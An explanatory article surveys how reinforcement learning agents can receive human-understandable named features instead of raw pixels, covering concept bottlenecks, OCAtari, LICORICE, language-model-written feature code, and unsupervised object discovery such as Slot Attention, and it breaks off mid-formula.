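# Human-understandable features instead of raw sensor input in reinforcement learning

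## What are named features, and how do they differ from pixels?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots and other problems that require a series of decisions. Before learning starts, a designer must choose what information the agent will receive. One option is raw input, which is unprocessed sensor data such as the pixels of a screen or the range readings of a laser scanner. Another is a list of named features, which are input variables whose meaning a person can state, such as "vertical position of the ball".

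Researchers use named features in the hope that people will find the resulting agents easier to inspect, explain and correct. Agents that learn from pixels usually use a deep neural network, a function with very many adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the agent turned left. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that engineers who understand a system can examine it before deployment and check that its decisions rest on meaningful relations, ideally causal ones, rather than spurious features.

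### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write as (S, A, T, R, γ) in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of possible states of the agent's world, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R gives the reward for each step. The discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k in the total, so with γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won now.

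A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. Value functions measure how good a policy is. V^π(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π, and Q^π(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π after that. At the start the agent has neither T nor R, so it has to act, record what happens and revise its estimates. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the revision after each step is

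Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, and α is the share of that gap which the update closes.

In many problems, the agent receives only an observation, which contains part of the information in the state. For example, a single screen image from a video game can show where a ball is but not where it is going. Pixels and named features are both observations, produced from the same hidden state in different ways.

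### One moment of Pong at five levels

Pong is an Atari version of table tennis. Each player slides a paddle up and down one edge of the screen and scores when the ball gets past the other player. Suppose the agent has the right-hand paddle and the ball is coming towards it. The table gives invented coordinates for the centre of each object, measured in pixels from the top left corner, so a larger second number means lower on the screen.

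| Level | What the agent receives at this moment | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Colour pixels | Red, green and blue values for each pixel of a 210 × 160 screen | 100,800 numbers |
| Grey stack | Brightness of each pixel in four shrunken frames of 84 × 84 | 28,224 numbers |
| Object list | Ball (100, 90), one step ago (96, 88); own paddle (140, 110), then as now; opponent's paddle (16, 88), one step ago (16, 86) | 12 numbers |
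| Relational features | Ball 20 pixels above own paddle and 40 to its left; ball velocity (4, 2) | 4 numbers |
| Yes-or-no concepts | Ball above own paddle: yes. Ball approaching: yes | 2 answers |

A person can easily understand an Atari frame shown as a picture, but not as a list of colour pixel values, because no entry in the list has a fixed meaning. The value at row 90, column 100 may belong to the ball in one step and to the background in the next. With colour pixels, the designer hasn't discarded any information from the screen, but a single frame doesn't show motion, and it may lack some objects because they flicker.

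Standard agents receive a stack of small grey frames instead of the colour screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network, turned each frame grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four. These steps have barely changed since. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) repeats each action for four frames, takes the brighter value of each pixel over the last two to remove flicker, and converts colour to grey by the formula Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Under that formula, a pure red of strength 196 and a pure green of strength 100 become the same grey, about 59. This loses nothing in Pong, but colour carries meaning in other games. Shrinking also removes detail, so a paddle 16 pixels tall ends up about six pixels tall. Stacking frames lets the agent detect motion. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning*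 (2026) explains, one frame is not enough to predict what comes next because it does not show velocity, but a network can infer velocity by comparing several frames. A person can do the same with the four pictures side by side, with some effort.

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the Atari games that lists each object on the screen with its category, position, width, height and colour. Pong has three moving objects and two score displays. The paper's agents received only the horizontal and vertical positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. For Pong, that makes twelve numbers, and a person can understand each one if it is labelled.

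A list of objects leaves out the background. OCAtari defines an object as a small element with which the agent can interact, so the walls in Pong count as background. Omitting them does little harm, since an agent can learn from experience where the ball bounces. But in Ms. Pac-Man the background is the maze, and without it the list lacks most of what a player needs to plan a route.

Relational features are named features computed from two or more objects, such as the distance between them. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed set of features that includes distances along each axis, straight-line distance and the point where one object's path meets another. The set also includes some functions of a single object, such as speed and velocity. A relational feature such as "ball 20 pixels above own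 paddle" is close to how a person would describe the position, and the policy no longer has to do the subtraction itself. However, absolute position is lost. If the ball and paddle move up the screen together, the distances between them stay the same, although the ball may now be about to hit the top wall. A designer can avoid this by also giving the policy the original coordinates.

*Yes-or-no concepts* are the easiest input to read, but they leave out quantities. In the example, the ball is 40 pixels to the left of the paddle and 20 above it, and it moves 4 pixels right and 2 down per step. It will reach the paddle's current height in ten steps, just as it reaches the paddle, so the paddle should stay where it is. The four relational numbers are enough to work this out. If the agent knows only that the ball is above the paddle and approaching, the obvious rule is to move the paddle up,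 and the paddle then has to come back down.

### Small, object-based and understandable

Further down the table, the input becomes smaller, is divided into objects, and has named features. These are separate changes, and outside Pong an input can have some of these properties without the others.

An input can be small and still unreadable. Some researchers have trained agents directly on the Atari console's 128 bytes of working memory, an input about 220 times smaller than the grey stack. Delfosse and colleagues point out in *OCAtari* that many of these bytes are irrelevant to play, and that in several games a single byte encodes an object's orientation, offset and category. They conclude that nobody can interpret an agent through such inputs.

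An input can also be organised by object without having named features. Some neural networks learn to split an image into objects and store each one in a vector, called a slot. Even if one slot reliably holds the ball, researchers would have to investigate to learn what each number in it measures.

Naming a feature does not guarantee that people will understand it. "Angle of joint 4: 0.61 radians" has an exact meaning, and a robotics engineer can learn a good deal from it, but most other people learn nothing. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about medicine, where doctors want explanations in clinical concepts and patients want them in everyday words. So "human-understandable" always means understandable to a particular audience. Glanois and colleagues list end-users, system designers and legislators as audiences with different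 needs, and write mostly from the designer's point of view.

A list of named features is also attractive because it is short, but it can grow quickly as objects are added. Three moving objects have three pairwise distances, while twenty have 190. Each of those distances has a clear name, but no person can keep track of them all.

### The concept bottleneck

Cameras deliver pixels, so outside a simulator something has to produce the names. One widely used design puts that step inside the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined it for ordinary prediction, with no agent involved. Their model has the form

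ŷ = f(g(x)), with g: ℝ^d → ℝ^k and f: ℝ^k → ℝ.

The input x is, for example, a knee X-ray made of d numbers. The function g turns it into k values, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept that radiologists use, such as "bone spurs" or "joint space narrowing". The function f then predicts the severity of the arthritis, ŷ, from those k values. People have annotated the training images with the true concepts c and the true severity y, and training moves each value in ĉ closer to its annotated value in c. The concept layer is called a "bottleneck" because f receives information about the image only through ĉ.

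Koh and colleagues compare several ways of training the two functions. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately to predict them. In the sequential version, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors. The joint version minimises the prediction error plus λ times the concept error, so a larger λ makes training push the k values harder to match their named concepts. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary black box, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model.

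The reason for accepting the constraint is that it allows intervention, which means correcting a feature's value by hand. A radiologist who notices that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that one value, and f recomputes the grade. If the model also has a direct path from x to y, the correction may be incomplete, because information about the spur can still reach y through that path. An intervention changes only a number in the model, not the patient, so it shows how the model uses "bone spur" but not whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

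*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the yes-or-no form, in which a sigmoid function converts each bottleneck value into a probability that the concept is present. A concept with several categories becomes several yes-or-no concepts. Designers label each bottleneck value with the concept they trained it to represent, but it may have learned to track something else. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

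The design needs some adjustment for reinforcement learning. Nobody annotates the correct action for each frame of Pong, so the last function has to learn from reward. Single-object attributes like wing colour are enough for classifying birds, but not for a game that depends on where objects are relative to each other. Delfosse and colleagues therefore chain two bottlenecks in their agents, called SCoBots. The agents turn frames into a list of objects, the objects into relational features, and the relational features into an action. The two bottlenecks are the third and fourth levels of the Pong table. In their experiments, the object list came from OCAtari, which can decode it from the game's memory, so the experiments tested the later steps but hardly tested vision.

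### Readable inputs and readable policies

An agent with named features can still be a black box. In Pong, for example, the OCAtari agents take twelve readable numbers as input, but they choose actions using a network with two layers of 64 units, which has 4,992 weights and biases before the output layer. A person can check each number against the screen and still not know why the paddle moved. Milani and colleagues note that agents that feed features into a network need further steps before a person can understand them.

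Glanois and colleagues organise their survey around three parts of an agent, which are its inputs, its model of the environment (transitions and rewards) and its decision-making. Any of these may be interpretable while the others are not. They also borrow two definitions that make "readable" more precise. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its operation by hand, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. A decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, is the standard example of a readable policy, but an extremely deep tree is not simulatable, while a neural network with a few hidden units may be.

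A policy can also be easy to follow when its inputs have no clear meaning. For example, the first of four tests in a decision tree might be whether the pixel at row 41, column 63 is brighter than 0.4. Anyone can follow the tree to an action, but they won't learn why that action is sensible, because the test has no meaning in the game. By the survey's definition, such a tree is simulatable but not decomposable. The survey therefore argues that the inputs must be intelligible if anyone is to understand the decisions later. On this argument, named features are necessary for a readable policy but not sufficient. SCoBots makes the policy readable by training a small network on the relational features and then converting it into a decision tree. Even then, the tree shows only what the policy does, and its rules may still rest on coincidences.

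Saulières (2026) makes the same distinction in a later review, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which first circulated in 2025 and is a different work from the survey by Milani and colleagues. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. The "Interpretable Policy" category has 88 entries and covers readable decision rules. The "Human-readable MDP" category has 49 and covers readable states, rewards and dynamics, including named features. Within that second category, the works closest to the Pong table are 13 on objects and relations and eight that transform raw states into something more legible. Saulières adds that explanation was not a goal of seven of the 13.

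### From objects to pixels and back

Objects entered reinforcement learning as a way to learn faster. Relational reinforcement learning dates from 1998, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes its typical policies as trees over relations between objects. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) gave the approach a particularly simple form. Its running example is a taxi on a grid that has to collect a passenger and drop them at a destination. The designer declares classes of object (taxi, passenger, destination, wall), attributes such as x and y, and yes-or-no relations such as "there is a wall immediately north of the taxi". The conditions that decide what an action will do then fit into seven characters. The string 1001001 means that there is a wall to the north, none to the south or east, and one to the west,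 that no passenger is waiting at the taxi's location, that the taxi is not at the destination, and that the passenger is aboard.

The algorithm learns by comparing such strings. Driving east moves the taxi one cell under both 1001001 and 1000001. The strings differ only in the fourth place, so the algorithm replaces that place with a wildcard, 100*001, and has learned that a wall to the west doesn't affect driving east. What it learns about one wall holds for all 26 in the grid, whereas a learner that treats each cell as unrelated to the others has to bump into every wall. Diuk and colleagues proved that, in worlds without chance, the number of informative examples needed grows only polynomially. People can also read the learned rules. But a person had to supply the classes and relations, and *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom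 and Rosman, 2018) later showed that the framework could learn only some kinds of task efficiently.

Deep Q-networks removed the need for a person to list the features. The 2013 version used one network architecture for seven Atari games, and nobody listed paddles, ghosts or walls for any of them. *Back to Basics* (2018) credits the 2015 paper in *Nature* by Mnih and colleagues with making the approach popular. Glanois and colleagues concede weaknesses in the older relational methods that help explain its appeal: those methods depended on hand-designed representations, adapted poorly when the task or the input changed, and were not suited to complex tasks or noisy real environments.

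Concept-based prediction had also fallen out of favour. Models that used it to recognise faces and animals appeared in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Researchers reconsidered the approach after evidence that the gap had narrowed. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, the joint bottleneck had a slightly lower error than the standard network on knee X-rays (0.418 against 0.441) and a somewhat higher error on bird species (19.9% against 17.5%). Object lists for Atari followed in 2023 and the SCoBots agents in 2024.

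Pixels nevertheless remain the default, and agents in the 2026 work on hard exploration still receive the stack of four grey frames. For one stage of training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are very rare, they also receive a fifth frame showing the screen when the agent last earned a reward. A person chose that frame for its meaning in the game, but the agent receives it as pixels.

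## How are features obtained when people supply the names?

A person can name a feature such as "vertical position of the ball" in a few seconds, but supplying its values takes much more work because the agent needs a new one at every step and may train for millions of steps. A program or model called a feature extractor turns raw input into the named features. A designer can build one from the simulator's variables or train one on labelled frames. More recently, researchers have had language models supply the labels or write the extractor's code.

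### Reading the simulator's variables

A simulator stores the position of each object in order to draw it, so a designer can often copy the features from the simulator without analysing images. This is easy in a grid world whose source code is available, but an Atari game keeps its state in 128 unlabelled bytes of memory, so someone has to work out what each byte represents.

Delfosse and colleagues did this for more than 40 games in OCAtari. They started with a simpler vision method. Most Atari objects have a few fixed colours, so the method searches the screen image for an object's colour where the object can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores have the same colour, but only the paddle appears between the white borders. They then had people, random agents and trained agents play the games while the vision method tracked the objects, and looked for correlations between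 each object's properties and each byte. They could also overwrite a byte and watch what changed on the screen, which helps show whether the byte controls an object or merely varies with it.

The value in the right byte often needs decoding. Many games add an offset to the stored position when they draw an object. River Raid stores some positions as a point on a grid plus an offset, and Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category. Some objects also need a separate check of whether they still exist. An earlier tool, AtariARI, listed memory locations for 22 games without this decoding, and Delfosse and colleagues judged that it gave enough information to play only 16 of them.

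Reading memory is about 50 times faster than the vision method on average, and it keeps track of objects that blink or overlap. The researchers tested it against the vision method, counting an object as correct if the two methods placed its centre within 5 pixels of each other. Their F1 score combines the share of objects in the memory list that the vision method also found with the share of objects found by the vision method that were also in the memory list. It averaged 93.9% over seven games, ranging from 87.4% in Ms. Pac-Man to 99.3% in Tennis.

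These figures measure agreement between two extractors, not accuracy against an independent record. Some disagreements come from errors in the vision method. For example, it can miss a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man that blinks off for a frame but is still in memory. But the 5-pixel tolerance is generous for small objects. Pong's ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 tall, so an estimate can miss it entirely and still count as correct.

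The method fails when the memory doesn't hold the information a player needs. Ms. Pac-Man's memory contains no description of the maze, so OCAtari can't recover one from it. The method also can't work for a robot with a camera, which has no such memory to read.

### Training a concept predictor on labelled frames

Without access to a simulator's variables, the extractor has to work from images. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write a policy of this kind as

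π(s) = f(g(s)),

which is the concept bottleneck applied to an agent. In their version, g is an image-processing network with a separate output for each concept, and f is a small network that chooses an action from the concept values. If a concept has several categories, f receives only the category that g rates as most probable.

The standard way to train both parts together follows Koh and colleagues' joint version, but replaces the prediction error with the usual reinforcement learning loss. Zabounidis and colleagues used this approach for teams of agents in 2023, calling their method CPM, and Ye and colleagues adapted it to single agents. In all five of their test environments, the concept error was 0.01 or less, and the agents earned at least 97% of the score of an agent trained on the true concept values.

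However, CPM needs a label for every state the agent visits in training, and each label gives the values of all the concepts for one frame. Training took 1 million labels in the easiest environment, 10 million in Pong and 15 million in Boxing. At five seconds a frame, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to produce the labels for Pong. The experiment was possible only because the simulators supplied the labels.

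### Why an agent's errors differ from a classifier's

One way to save labour is to label a few thousand frames at the start, train g on them and then keep it fixed. This often works for classification, where the model's output doesn't affect its next input. For example, misgrading one knee X-ray doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. In reinforcement learning, the agent's output is an action that helps determine the next frame.

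The frames therefore change as the agent learns. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a world whose states are numbered, starting near the agent's initial position. An untrained agent mostly stays among the low numbers, so early labels cover only the concepts that occur there. A better policy later reaches states that are missing from g's training data. The researchers tested the effect in PixelCartPole, where the agent sees only images and must move a cart to keep a pole upright. When they spent all 500 labels on the first frames the agent saw, it earned only 23% of the reference score. An untrained agent soon drops the pole, so the early frames include no states from after the pole has stayed up for hundreds of steps. In Pong, labelling the first 5,000 frames was enough to reach 98% of the reference score, perhaps because even an agent that plays badly sees the ball cross most of the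 screen.

One error can also make the next more likely. If an agent misreads the ball's position, it may move its paddle somewhere a good player never would, and frames like that are rare in the training data. Even independent errors add up over an episode. If an extractor reads 99% of frames correctly and any misreading ends the game, the chance of surviving 500 steps is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

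Many errors do much less harm, because the agent sees another frame a moment later and can correct itself. If f learns from g's actual output, it can also adapt to a consistent error, such as a ball that g always places three pixels too high. With 1,000 labels in Pong, Ye and colleagues' agent earned 99% of the reference score even though 65% of its concept values were wrong. A value counted as wrong even if it was off by a single unit, so many of these errors may have been tiny. Still, a person inspecting the agent would have seen wrong values about two-thirds of the time.

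### Choosing which frames to label

LICORICE is a training method that spreads a small labelling budget over the whole course of training. It divides B labels equally among M rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and keep each state it visits with a small probability p, until the pool holds τ times as many states as the round has labels. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so skipping most of them usually makes the pool more varied.
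2. Train several separate concept models on the labels collected so far. Find the states in the pool on which their predictions differ most, get labels for a batch of those, and repeat until the round's labels run out.
3. Continue training the main concept predictor g on the labels from all rounds.
4. Freeze g and train f by reinforcement learning. The improved policy then collects the states for the next round.

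For a concept with categories, the disagreement among N models about state s is

α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σ_i [g_i(s) = c],

where the bracket is 1 if model i predicts category c and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues used five models. If three of them predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, α is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and if all five agree, it is 0. For continuous concepts, the measure is the variance of the predictions.

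In PixelCartPole, for example, the researchers used four rounds of 125 labels. Each pool held 1,250 states, and with p = 0.02 the agent had to pass through about 62,500 states to fill one. In Boxing and Pong, f tended to get stuck in behaviour learned in the early rounds, so at the end the researchers trained a new f from scratch and added a penalty for departing from the previous policy. The penalty keeps the new agent among states similar to those already labelled.

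The table shows the results with labels from the simulators and with labels from GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. DoorKey is a grid world in which the agent needs a key to open a door and reach a goal. In DynamicObstacles, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. Scores are percentages of the reference score. Concept error is the mean squared error in PixelCartPole and the share of wrong values in the other environments. In Boxing, a position within 5 pixels counts as correct.

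| Environment | Concepts | Labelled frames | Score, simulator labels | Concept error, simulator labels | Score, GPT-4o labels | Concept error, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 99% | 0.05 | 83% | 0.31 |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 99% | 0.00 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 100% | 0.05 | 22% | 0.98 |
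| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 100% | 0.24 | 13% | 0.71 |

With simulator labels, LICORICE roughly matched CPM's scores using 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. Its concept predictions were clearly less accurate only in Pong. Its advantage over simpler ways of using the same number of labels varied a lot. The best of three alternatives scored 36% in PixelCartPole and 89% in DoorKey, but 96% in Boxing, 98% in Pong and 99% in DynamicObstacles.

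Ye and colleagues also removed one component at a time. With a single round of labelling, the score in PixelCartPole fell to 53%, direct evidence that the shift in visited states matters there. In DoorKey, a single round left the score unchanged, but the concept error rose from 0.05 to 0.09. Keeping consecutive frames in the pool hurt DoorKey most (a score of 78%), and dropping selection by disagreement hurt DynamicObstacles most (a score of 58%, with very large differences between runs). Updating g can also disrupt the agent, because f has learned to use the old predictions. In DoorKey, the agent's reward dipped when the second round began.

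Ye and colleagues took their labels from source code in three environments and from decoded game memory in Boxing and Pong, so no person labelled a frame. They treat these simulator labels as perfect human annotation. Human labellers get tired and make mistakes, and the experiments don't show how well the method works with their labels. A person also has to choose the concepts beforehand, which is a separate problem.

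### Labels from a vision-language model

When GPT-4o supplied the labels, a person still had to name each concept and describe it in a prompt. For DoorKey, this meant explaining that the red triangle was the agent, that the yellow cell was the door, and how to number the squares.

The results were usable in the two grid worlds and poor elsewhere. Even in DoorKey, GPT-4o was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In DynamicObstacles, which has a smaller grid, it got the agent's coordinates wrong only 3% to 4% of the time, but the direction the agent was facing wrong 20% of the time. In Boxing, its estimate of each fighter coordinate was off by more than 5 pixels at least two thirds of the time.

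In PixelCartPole, GPT-4o's labels for the pole's angle may have contained very little information, even though their mean squared error was only 0.01. The angle only ranges from −0.21 to 0.21 radians. If the true angles were spread evenly over that range, a labeller who always answered "exactly upright" would have an error of about 0.015. The error was much larger, at 0.63, for how fast the pole was turning, which requires comparing frames.

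Extra labels didn't reliably help. In Boxing, the score fell from 34% with 1,000 GPT-4o labels to 22% with 3,000. A network trained on many labels can average out a labeller's random mistakes, but it learns the mistakes the labeller makes every time. In both grid worlds, the trained predictor had almost exactly the same error rate as GPT-4o.

In Pong, the error rate was a poor guide to how well the agent played. With GPT-4o labels, 71% of the concept values were wrong and the agent scored 13%, while with 1,000 simulator labels, 65% were wrong and the agent scored 99%. The most likely explanation is that the simulator-trained predictor was usually close to the right value and the GPT-4o-trained predictor was not. The error rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every value that isn't an exact match as wrong, however close it is.

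GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well read these screens more accurately. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is instead designed to tolerate bad labels. A vision-language model produces concepts about the objects that matter for a task. The policy learns to reconstruct these concepts rather than receiving them as input, and it earns extra reward according to how accurately it does so, which directs its exploration towards those objects. The method coped with deliberately added errors, and a robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts at a real manipulation task. However, the policy's decisions no longer pass through the concepts, so a person can't correct a concept and expect the action to change accordingly, as they could with a bottleneck.

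### Features written as code

A language model can also write a program that computes the features. Researchers then call the model a limited number of times instead of once per label, and they can read the program to see what a feature means.

In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and of each variable in the simulator's state, and asked for a Python function that computes additional features. In a maze whose state held only the coordinates of the agent and its target, GPT-4 added the distance between them. It also wrote a function that gives extra reward based on the new features. The researchers trained agents briefly with several candidate functions, reported the results to GPT-4 and asked for improved versions.

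Part of that feedback was a Lipschitz constant for each feature, which measures how abruptly the reward can change as the feature changes. For a feature x and reward r, it is the largest value of

|r₁ − r₂| / |x₁ − x₂|

over pairs of recorded states. A high value means that two states can look almost alike and have very different rewards, which makes the value function harder to learn. In Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the constant was 560 for the original state and 168 for GPT-4's features.

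On five simulated locomotion tasks, the agents scored 29% more on average than agents trained by the same algorithm on the original state and reward. With the new features but no extra reward, the gain was still 24%, most of it from two tasks. On six robotics tasks, the complete method raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points, but the features alone helped only in a pushing task, where success rose from 7% to 78%.

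The method automates the design of relational features, but it needs variables that have already been measured and named. The policy receives the original state along with the new features. GPT-4 named the new features in its code comments, and these names need checking. For example, in Swimmer, where a jointed body moves by applying torques at its joints, one run produced a feature called "the sum of torques applied". But torques are the agent's actions, and the function receives only the state, so unless the state records the torques, the code must compute something else.

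Later work extends the idea to teams of agents and to language-model agents. In *LERO* (2025), a language model writes extra features and rewards for the teams. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), programs turn the text of an interaction into variables such as the agent's current location and the places it has already searched.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, went further and replaced the agent's usual observation. Their system, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write one program for the features and another for the reward. It trains agents with these programs, keeps the successful ones and asks Claude to modify them, until it has produced 30 candidates. A run costs about $3 to $11 in model fees and takes one to seven hours on a graphics processor.

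The final agents succeeded in 99%, 99% and 85% of episodes in three grid worlds of increasing difficulty. They succeeded in 45% of episodes when a robot arm had to follow a moving point, and in 48% when a four-legged robot had to withstand pushes. When LIMEN could change only the reward, success fell to 19% and 1% in the two harder grid worlds, so the features mattered greatly there. When LIMEN could change only the features, the arm never succeeded. As with GPT-4's features for locomotion, the programs read the simulator's state. The search also selects programs for success, not readability, and allows up to 512 features, so a person might understand every line of a program and still be unable to follow the agent's input.

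Starting from pixels is harder, but *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system that does it with very little human labour. GPT-4o proposes features from example frames, such as the position of the next gate in the Atari game Skiing. The Segment Anything model divides each image into regions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that identifies the relevant regions and computes the features from them. The system calculates velocities by subtracting positions in successive frames, so no model has to estimate motion from the images.

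The code was unreliable, so the researchers generated 50 programs for each environment. They discarded those that crashed or gave the same output for every image, and chose the largest group of programs with identical outputs. In Skiing, 72% of the programs agreed. In a grid world, 74% gave constant outputs and the chosen group contained two of the 50 programs. In a driving task, 90% gave constant outputs and the chosen group again contained two programs. The researchers attribute the low agreement mainly to different ways of scaling relative distances, but two matching programs are still weak evidence that either is right.

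Dividing images into regions is also slow. In Skiing, the code took 308 seconds to process 128 frames, and the researchers estimated that training a single agent with it would take weeks. They trained a small network on 7,000 images to imitate the code, and it processed frames more than 20,000 times faster. The network matched the code closely on most features, with about 95% to 100% accuracy on yes-or-no ones, but nobody compared the code's output with the true values. If the code mistakes a decoration for the skier, a perfect imitation will too, and some of the example labels Claude worked from contained that mistake. The network also learns from frames that an exploration policy collected before the main training began. Unlike LICORICE, iTRACE does not later add frames from the states that the improved agent visits.

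## Can an agent find the objects by itself?

The extractors described so far start with a list of things to look for, written by a person or a language model. Unsupervised object discovery doesn't need this list. Researchers train a network on unlabelled images, usually by making it compress each image and then redraw it. They design the network so that it must store the image as several separate parts, which they hope will correspond to the objects.

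### Slot Attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that much of the later work builds on. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into N feature vectors, one for each small region, and adds the region's position. Slot Attention then sorts the contents of these vectors into K slots. The designer chooses K, for example seven for scenes with up to six objects and a background.

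Each slot starts as a random draw from the same learned distribution. The module then updates all the slots together, three times in the experiments. It first scores how well each feature x_i matches each slot s_j:

M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D,

where k and q are learned linear maps into D dimensions. A softmax turns the scores into shares:

a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il).

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of any one feature add up to 1. If one slot takes 90% of a feature, only 10% is left for the others, which is why Locatello and colleagues describe the slots as competing. It also means that the slots together have to account for every part of the image. The update for each slot is a weighted mean of the features:

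u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij,

where v is a third learned linear map. Finally, a gated recurrent unit, a small network that has learned how much of an old value to keep, combines s_j and u_j into the new slot. All slots share the same unit.

As a toy example, suppose each feature is a single number, the three linear maps change nothing, and the recurrent unit replaces each slot with its update. Two patches of a Pong screen show the ball and have the features 2 and 1. A third patch shows a paddle and has the feature −2. Slot A starts at 0.5 and slot B at −0.5. In the first round, the first ball patch scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 with slot A and −1 with slot B, so slot A's share of the patch is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88 and slot B's is 0.12.

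| Round | A's share of first ball patch | A's share of second ball patch | A's share of paddle patch | Slot A afterwards | Slot B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 1.30 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 1.50 | −1.71 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.51 | −1.88 |

After three rounds, slot A is close to the average of the two ball patches and slot B is close to the paddle. If their starting values had been swapped, slot A would have ended up with the paddle. The random start is necessary because two slots with the same starting value would each take half of every patch and stay identical.

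To train the module, the researchers add a decoder that draws each slot separately as a full-size picture, with a colour c_j and a mask value for every pixel. A softmax over the slots turns the mask values at each pixel into weights m_j that add up to 1, and the redrawn image is

x̂ = Σ_j m_j c_j.

Training reduces the difference between x̂ and the original, and this objective doesn't refer to objects. But each slot is a short vector, and the decoder has to draw that slot's part of the picture from it alone, so a compact region with a consistent colour and shape is much easier to store than scattered pieces of several things.

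Locatello and colleagues evaluated Slot Attention with the adjusted Rand index, leaving out the background. The index measures how well a model groups pixels of the same object together, and is about 0 for random grouping and 100% for perfect grouping. Slot Attention scored 98.8%, 91.3% and 99.5% on three sets of synthetic scenes, the last after they excluded one outlying run. When they replaced the attention step with an ordinary network, the first score fell to 60.4%. The scenes consisted of simple coloured shapes, so these figures are close to a best case.

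### Boxes and positions

Unlike slots, *SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives each object's position in a form that a person can read. It divides the image into a grid, for example 16 by 16 cells, and detects at most one nearby object per cell. For each cell, the network outputs whether an object is present, the position and size of its bounding box, its depth (which determines which objects cover others) and a vector describing its appearance. A separate module draws the background.

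The position is a named feature because the decoder draws the object as a small patch and pastes it onto the canvas at that position. A wrong position misplaces the object and raises the error. Only the appearance vector has entries without names.

In return, the designer has to specify roughly how large objects are. If the expected size is too small, the model may split one large object across several boxes, and if it is too large, the model may miss small objects. Lin and colleagues sometimes reduced the splitting by adding a penalty for objects that reach the edge of their box.

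In computer-generated rooms with 18 to 24 objects, SPACE had an average precision of 0.89, where a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half. Lin and colleagues had no true boxes for Atari games, so they could only show example pictures, which looked good. In River Raid, for instance, SPACE separated the moving river from the objects on it. Two models that divide a scene into full-size component images failed on Atari, which the researchers attributed to the games' small, irregular objects.

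### Learning from motion

Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022) later tested these models on Atari in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*, using object labels from OCAtari. Over eight games, SPACE had an average F-score of only 38%, and it did badly even in Pong. Slot Attention had an average adjusted Rand index of 4%. A likely reason in Pong is that the ball covers 8 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so leaving it out of the redrawn image barely increases a model's error.

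The researchers' remedy, called MOC, adds two training signals taken from sequences of frames. The first uses optical flow, a family of methods for estimating which pixels move between frames. The moving regions tell the model where to expect objects. The second relies on the fact that objects rarely vanish from one frame to the next. For every object o in one frame and every object o′ in the next, it adds to the loss

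λ · S(o, o′),
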